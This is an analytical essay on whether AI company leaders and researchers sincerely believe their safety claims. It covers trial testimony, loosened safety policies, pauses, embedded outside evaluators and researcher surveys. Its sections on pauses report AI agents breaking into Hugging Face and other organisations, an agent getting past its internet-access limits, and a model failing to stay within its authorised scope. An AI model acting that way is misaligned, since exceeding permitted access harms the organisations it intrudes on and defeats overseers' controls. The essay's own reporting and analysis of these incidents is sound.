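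William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, implied that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever somebody else was in charge. Savitt was paid to make this case, but the documents support him. Musk's fear of DeepMind in 2016 looks sincere, since he expressed it privately and offered to spend money because of it. But his view of which companies were dangerous changed. He could have argued that profit is safe only under his control, but he described a different principle to the jury. This comparison favours strategic speech or motivated reasoning over a well-founded belief as the explanation.

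Altman's testimony is more consistent with his emails. According to Fortune (2026), he said that he and his co-founders had thought AGI should not be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". In a June 2015 email, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including Musk and himself, decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. Five people chosen by Altman would have been a very small group to decide on humanity's behalf, but the proposal would not have put one person in control.

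Altman also testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. He had told Musk much the same in a 2022 text message, adding that he had never held shares in OpenAI. The claim about funding is true only if OpenAI had to build the most powerful models itself, which is what the frontier argument is supposed to establish. Altman also had a financial interest even without shares, because, as Musk's lawyers pointed out, OpenAI did business with companies in which he had invested, including the energy company Helion and the chip maker Cerebras.

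Altman has made at least one statement about his own power that went against his interests. OpenAI's board fired him in 2023, but he was back within days. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* describes a podcast interview, raised at the trial, in which he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. The admission is useful evidence that a formal safeguard failed, but Altman risked little by making it because he had already returned to the job.

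### Positions in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026. He wrote that he was concerned no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports that he asked for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed, but did not ask the whole industry to slow down.

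"No lab" includes his own, so this is a statement against interest. He also gave up part of the argument that progress is inevitable. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), he accepts in *An Alien Mind* that developers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards AI that improves itself. Someone looking for excuses would more likely say that nobody had a choice.

The table lists his position alongside those of the heads of four companies. These five men have unusual power over what their companies do, but their statements are not a representative sample of opinion at those companies.

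| Leader | Position in 2026 | What the statement costs him |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Agrees on the need to slow down; called Pachocki's essay "an important post" | Little, unless OpenAI slows down before its rivals |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Would support a pause if every competitor paused | Nothing until all the others agree |
| Musk, xAI | Says that the pursuit of profit makes AI unsafe; wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's call to slow down | Embarrassment, since xAI seeks profit; but the first claim helped his lawsuit |
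| Zuckerberg, Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | Nothing, since it leaves Meta free to continue |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | Says that no laboratory's safety methods justify full speed for much longer | Customers' and investors' confidence in OpenAI |

Leaders give up little by supporting a pause on the condition that their rivals join, but they may still be sincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that wanted to slow down would often be right to wait until its rivals agreed. Sincere and cynical leaders would therefore both take Hassabis's position.

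Zuckerberg has been consistently optimistic about AI for a decade. In April 2016 a *New York Times* journalist asked Musk's office to respond to remarks in which Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and the danger "farfetched". In September 2026 ETV Bharat reported his comments against a slowdown. Because his optimism long predates the current boom, it fits better with the idea that optimists are more likely to end up running AI laboratories than with the idea that leaders' beliefs changed as the money grew. But Facebook (now Meta) already had a large AI laboratory in 2016 and was offering researchers around $1 million a year, so he wasn't a neutral observer then either.

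### Whether the warnings are marketing

Zuckerberg called people who talked about the danger fearmongers. A more cynical theory is that AI companies warn of danger because they profit from it. A system that might end civilisation sounds valuable to investors, and regulation can keep smaller competitors out. Pachocki's essay offers some support for this theory. He wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue until AI systems were improving themselves, an impressive claim for a company that hopes to go public in 2027. The essay appeared days after OpenAI unveiled a new model, while critics were attacking the company for not disclosing that its agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI therefore had reason to appear both powerful and responsible.

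But marketing explains some parts of the essay much better than others. A prediction of self-improving AI might attract investors. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also writes that he thinks nobody can monitor AI agents well enough, which would not reassure a company deciding whether to give one access to its computers. He could have left that admission out if the essay were only an advertisement.

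The early emails also make it hard to believe that the fear was invented to sell products, because Musk, Sutskever and Brockman wrote about catastrophe when OpenAI had nothing to sell. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, privately told Musk about a conversation with Altman. She said the rapid improvement of a bot that played the video game Dota was making people inside the company worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Laboratory leaders could still be exaggerating in 2026, when the same claims have far greater commercial value.

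Support for regulation has a mixed history too. In his first email to Musk, Altman wrote that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". He had no company to protect at that point, so he was unlikely to be trying to keep rivals out. A month later he suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. He could then introduce it by saying that the work had made him think about what limits the world needed, although he had already been thinking about them. His support was sincere, but this presentation would have made it more persuasive and made starting a laboratory look like the source of his concern for safety.

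Whether Pachocki's safety standards would favour OpenAI depends on how governments wrote them. If compliance mainly required lawyers and paperwork, a large company could afford it more easily than a small one. If the standards applied only to the most capable models and could block a release, they would restrict OpenAI and its closest rivals most.

Pachocki also wrote that the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is the frontier argument again, and it suits his employer. Unusually, he added that developers "must not let that become an excuse for recklessness", and that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models on its own if necessary. OpenAI risks little by the warning, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it keeps the promise to stop.

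## What laboratories did when safety promises met competition

OpenAI gave up nothing when Pachocki promised that it would stop on its own if necessary. Such a promise is more informative about a company once keeping it would mean losing revenue or a place at the frontier. Developers who believe that careful development comes first should sometimes accept those losses. Motivated reasoning would instead lead them to find good reasons for dropping the promise around the time it began to constrain them.

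Companies can also drop a promise because they have learned something. But if the reason a company gives was already available when it made the promise, the evidence probably didn't change, though keeping the promise may have become harder.

### Promises that companies loosened

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes an unusually bold promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI has evidently not applied the clause, since in late 2026 it was still competing with every other large laboratory. But it hasn't clearly broken the promise either, because it judges for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI, and can always decide that the conditions are not met.

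Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI leaders founded it to make AI safer, it has more revenue than OpenAI, and its chief executive thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors. If OpenAI still took the clause seriously, it would probably explain why Anthropic doesn't qualify.

American competition law is an obstacle to applying the clause. Felstead writes that it may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety, particularly if they agree to limit output or divide up a market. A deal in which OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic might look like such an agreement. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what kinds of cooperation were legal. The two companies took a much smaller step in 2025, when they ran a joint pilot exercise in evaluating alignment.

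In 2018, after employees protested against its work for a military drone project, Google published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It removed these exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote in a company blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then announced partnerships with defence companies, so Google also risked losing government business to them.

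Google's reason was partly new, because the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI had changed how many people saw military work. But this reason justifies dropping the ban on weapons much better than dropping the limit on surveillance, since a democracy can lead in AI without surveillance that violates international norms. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights.

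OpenAI set out in advance when it might loosen its safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework specifies the safeguards a dangerous model needs, and the April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

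This is the replacement argument written as company policy. It makes some sense, because withholding a model does less good once an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. Two companies with this rule couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other, since each would have to stay more careful than the other. But the rest would measure themselves against the least careful developer, and OpenAI alone would decide whether the rule's conditions were met.

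OpenAI has also restricted a valuable product under its framework. In September 2026, the company judged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the framework's highest level of cyber danger. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

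Anthropic could have given most of that reason in 2023, when it already had rivals who might not stop. A defender could reply that in 2023 it was reasonable to hope governments would soon impose similar rules on everyone, and that this hope had faded by 2026. The new policy also fits the frontier argument better than the old one did, because if pausing alone makes the world more dangerous, a careful company shouldn't promise to do it.

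The timing still looks convenient. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap that accompanies the new policy, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It withdrew the promise about a year before that date.

The roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic describes as "subject to change", though the company says it will try not to make them less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. By May 2026 it had moved the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security research project from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more immediate security improvements. It had also decided not to set a further goal on data retention, saying other internal processes would keep that work moving. Both explanations are plausible. Anthropic recorded the changes on the same page and archived the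 old goals, so outsiders can see each revision, but they can't force the company to meet the original date.

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

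On 20 September an agent in another training run got past the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

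Shelving a nearly finished flagship model is expensive. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was well below its own outlook, and the missing model and Anthropic's success may both have contributed. But a company that cared only about money might also have shelved the model. Few customers would let an agent use their computers if it tended to access other people's without permission, and by September OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

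Anthropic also stopped some work after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies stopped after a specific and embarrassing failure. That was better than continuing, but it is weak evidence that either would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an incident. OpenAI's first pause also seems to have been too short or too narrow, because the next escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

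### Calling for a slowdown during a speed-up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for asking the industry in September to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

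His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, in which companies would admit outside evaluators. In the second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

Neither of Amodei's reasons existed in 2023, when he thinks a slowdown would have made little sense. This supports the view that he changed his mind because the evidence changed. He argues that developers could not have used extra time in 2023 to study alignment in such weak models. But he also writes that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI, and that gaining this time is "surely a good thing". That was equally true in 2023, because governments could have used an extra year to write the laws he now says are urgent, however weak the models were.

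Amodei's view at each date also suited his company. A pause in 2023 would have left Anthropic behind OpenAI, while a coordinated slowdown in 2026 would help it keep its lead. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but better models caused both Anthropic's rise and the growing danger, so the two would have coincided anyway.

Anthropic's position on a complete pause is harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported one if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to the same conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly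 whether a pause would still be undesirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei thinks it would be, rivals' refusal to stop is not his main reason for continuing.

Karpf predicted in September that Anthropic would revise its proposals if they got in its way. He also objected that the proposals all favour Anthropic, and accused Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. He would rather see existing regulators act, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

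Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that following the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. These positions would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and stricter state laws, so they are hard to explain as a bid for advantage. Karpf is right, though, that Anthropic could easily follow many of the other rules, because it already does much of what they would require.

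Meanwhile, Anthropic was speeding up. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration from internal data that it examined from 12 August to 29 October, a period that included the September essay. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

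Amodei had not promised to slow down alone, so this doesn't mean Anthropic broke a promise. METR's estimate compares October 2026 with a period that ended a year earlier, so it can't show whether anything changed after 12 September. It does show that a company can call for an industry-wide slowdown while giving up little itself.

METR's other findings bear more directly on whether Anthropic judges itself fairly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid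 Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat.

A company that sets its own threshold and decides when it has crossed it has a lot of room for wishful thinking. Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, is also a founder with a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. He replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. An honest judgment could easily have gone either way, but if the company's was wrong, the error favoured carrying on.

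### Anthropic's voluntary steps in November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if unsatisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces reactions to the essay, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

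Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability research. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Most of them are weaker than the rules he wants Congress to impose on every frontier company:

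| Subject | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use | Outside evaluators report what they find, and Anthropic decides what to do |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company would admit them | Six METR employees began work in October |
| Wait before a new frontier model can help to build the next one | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 14 days |
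| Overall pace | No training or release above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks; general releases on hold |

Safety work is exempt from both waiting periods. If a longer wait would let rivals overtake Anthropic, that would explain the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90. This explanation is consistent with the frontier argument, but it also means competition is already making Anthropic accept less caution than its chief executive thinks the law should require.

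Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic was giving up time to an active rival. The effect on the speed of AI is much smaller. Suppose that Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks and otherwise kept going at twice its old speed. In a year it would still achieve

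$$2 \times \frac{46}{52} \approx 1.8$$

times as much as it used to. Since research continues while pretraining waits, the real reduction is probably smaller. In Gan's model, too, restraint by one laboratory brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

The November delay is still better evidence of sincerity than the summer pauses, because Anthropic held back a model when no public failure had forced it to. The delay also fits the revised scaling policy, which makes pausing conditional on a significant lead, since Anthropic had a lead in November and gave up some of it by delaying.

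The announcement came within two weeks after the stock-market listing, when the new shareholders had already bought. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. Investors may have liked the delay, or the prospect of a law that slowed Anthropic's rivals. One morning's trading is limited evidence, but there is little sign that investors punished the company for its caution.

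Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, objected that the proposals would let incumbents with armies of lawyers write the rules and shut others out, according to remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the objection, but the exemption wouldn't help a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier. Representative Greg Casar thought the plan was too weak. He told his followers that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

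### Whether the embedded evaluators are at work

The Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

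Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing only one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors.

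OpenAI acted later, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he finds that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the people sitting next to them earn, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud Andersen failed to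 stop, and cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The comparison with Andersen is only partly fair. Enron paid Andersen, whereas METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it free use of their models. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The worries about future jobs and daily contact are stronger. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, even agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients.

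METR's November findings embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before its listing, which suggests that the company had not captured METR. The findings may also have pleased some investors who saw "twice as fast" as good news. But the assessment began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how METR will behave after months of working inside the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good safety reason, but the redactions would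 also protect Anthropic's lead, so they are little evidence of which consideration mattered more.

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's future assessors, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run. The clearest test would be a case in which evaluators advised against a release the company badly wanted.

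### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Altman and Amodei made their pledges on evaluators in mid-September. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check those controls, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

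Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories agreed to meet to develop standards. The text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops.

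The Accord brings in companies that had promised less. Zuckerberg, who saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, welcomed it as "a significant positive step". His support is easy to understand, because the Accord doesn't limit how fast Meta can develop AI or penalize Meta for ignoring it. It added little for Anthropic, which had already committed to giving outside evaluators much deeper access.

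The Accord may even have made Altman's promise easier to forget. It requires an outside evaluator but does not require giving one an employee's level of access. When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, it said they fulfilled its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's 12 September promise, and he hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller access.

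## What staff, departing researchers and outside experts believe

If a stake in AI makes people think better of it, researchers at AI companies should be more optimistic than similar researchers elsewhere. Surveys allow only a rough comparison. Their questions are mostly about AI in general, not one company's effect on the world, and their published results don't report separately on people who work at frontier developers.

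### AI researchers as a group

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of a survey that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

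On average, these researchers saw an 18.3% chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. But they split almost evenly on which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

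If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% saw a one in ten chance of catastrophe or worse and still did not prefer a slower pace. Fearing AI while wanting to press on is therefore probably not limited to people who own shares in frontier companies. AI Impacts thinks those people are under-represented in its sample, because frontier companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. Its figures are more useful as a baseline for the wider field than as a guide to what company staff believe.

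O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the series for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, and note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it. They instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more from day to day about disinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues also have a point of view, since they call existential risks "speculative" and would rather see policymakers work on other harms.

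### Company researchers and academics

Some surveys separate experts in industry from those in universities. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. The experts answered between August and October 2024, and Pew asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions.

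Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts also had more to gain, since 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But they also know far more about AI and differ from the public in many other ways. Expert opinion also differed by gender, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting a positive effect.

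Among AI experts, 60% of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so those at companies aren't simply more trusting of institutions.

This result could arise because working for a company improves people's opinion of companies, because people who distrust companies stay at universities, or because company researchers have watched their colleagues work and have good reasons to trust them. The category of company expert is also broad, and includes people who build forecasting software for supermarkets as well as people who train Claude. And nearly four in ten of the company experts doubted companies like their own, which is a lot if self-interest is shaping their views.

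O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London found smaller differences between sectors. They invited 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. The 87% includes people who thought the two balance, so the share who thought AI does more good than harm is lower.

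Industry researchers were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet 43% of them thought companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, close to the 47% of academics. Such a rule would cost AI companies a great deal. If loyalty or money strongly affected industry researchers' opinions, this gap should have been larger, although many of them probably work for firms that would never have to pay for the data.

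In the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). Believing that AGI is inevitable and dangerous is not in itself a reason to hurry. People who want AGI may find it easy to believe that nobody can stop it, or people who already believe that may see no point in delay. Most of these respondents worked at universities, so owning shares in AI laboratories can't be the whole explanation.

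Differences in knowledge make all these comparisons harder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, although highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A researcher at a laboratory with a large alignment team has probably heard more about the dangers and the possible defences. If her views differ from a professor's, the cause might be this knowledge rather than her financial stake in the laboratory.

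These surveys are also two years old, a long time in this field. The most recent figures come from an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of those who answered, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, 29% expected it to be bad, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The sample is too small to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

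### What laboratory researchers say off the record

The journalist Jasmine Sun has talked to the people the surveys miss. She speaks with researchers from frontier laboratories off the record, for an hour each, and asks how optimistic or pessimistic they are about AI. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a podcast interview from June, she says that some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. She gives no count, so her account can show which reasons exist inside the laboratories but not how common each is.

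Many of the researchers believed that the possible benefits, such as cures for all diseases and a life of leisure, would justify harm in the near term. Many also made the frontier argument, that someone would build superintelligence anyway and that being at the frontier was the best way to influence how it turned out. They said this in private to someone who had promised not to name them, so it seems to be what they really think.

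Others said they wanted a secure stake in the future for themselves and their families because they expected AI to cause enormous disruption. People who say this openly aren't hiding their self-interest from themselves, but it may still make the altruistic reasons easier for them to accept.

Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, and almost all of them had no idea. They expected mass job losses within a few years and thought young people would suffer most. Their pessimism is presumably some evidence that they are not in denial about their work, though a researcher can admit that AI will destroy jobs without asking whether her own company is making a catastrophe more likely.

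Sun also met a few influential people in the wider AI community who did not mind whether humans stayed in charge, or would even prefer that they didn't. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. She doesn't think this view is common inside the laboratories. Someone who holds it could sincerely call the work beneficial while hoping for an outcome that most people would consider a disaster.

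She thinks status also influences people. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow down, and she believes this steers young researchers away from safety work and towards making models more capable. She thinks technical safety research suffers less from this, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. If she is right, some of the industry's optimism comes from wanting the respect of friends, and would persist even if nobody owned shares.

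### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people had signed by 29 July. They wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then, they wrote, advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

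The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" in which going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Signing took little courage at most of these companies, because senior people signed too. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders; Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. At Meta, the chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks", but two months later Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down.

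The 1,171 people who signed the statement did not necessarily believe that their own work was net harmful. A person who thinks her company makes the race safer could consistently sign, because the statement blames competition rather than any particular company. So could a person who thinks her company does harm but would be replaced if it stopped. People can also sign a text without agreeing with all of it or expecting it to succeed. Almost none of the early signatories of the 2023 pause letter interviewed for *Why They're Worried* had much hope of a pause, and one of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

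It is also hard to tell what the people who didn't sign believe. The signatories came from at least five companies, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about 22% of the 5,300 people it employed by November. Some people who didn't sign may have thought the statement too weak or too alarming, and some may never have seen it.

The statement is good evidence that many people inside the laboratories feel the pressure that the race models assume, and are willing to say so under their own names.

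### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

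Stanciuc (2026) describes Coxon's argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't claim it was fake. He said researchers could see the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

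He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic, where he also worked, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one man's impression, but it fits the idea that the more worried researchers choose Anthropic.

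Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post). He named nobody, so outsiders can't check this. If it is true, it is evidence that they strategically play down the danger in public, whereas many critics suspect them of exaggerating it to impress investors.

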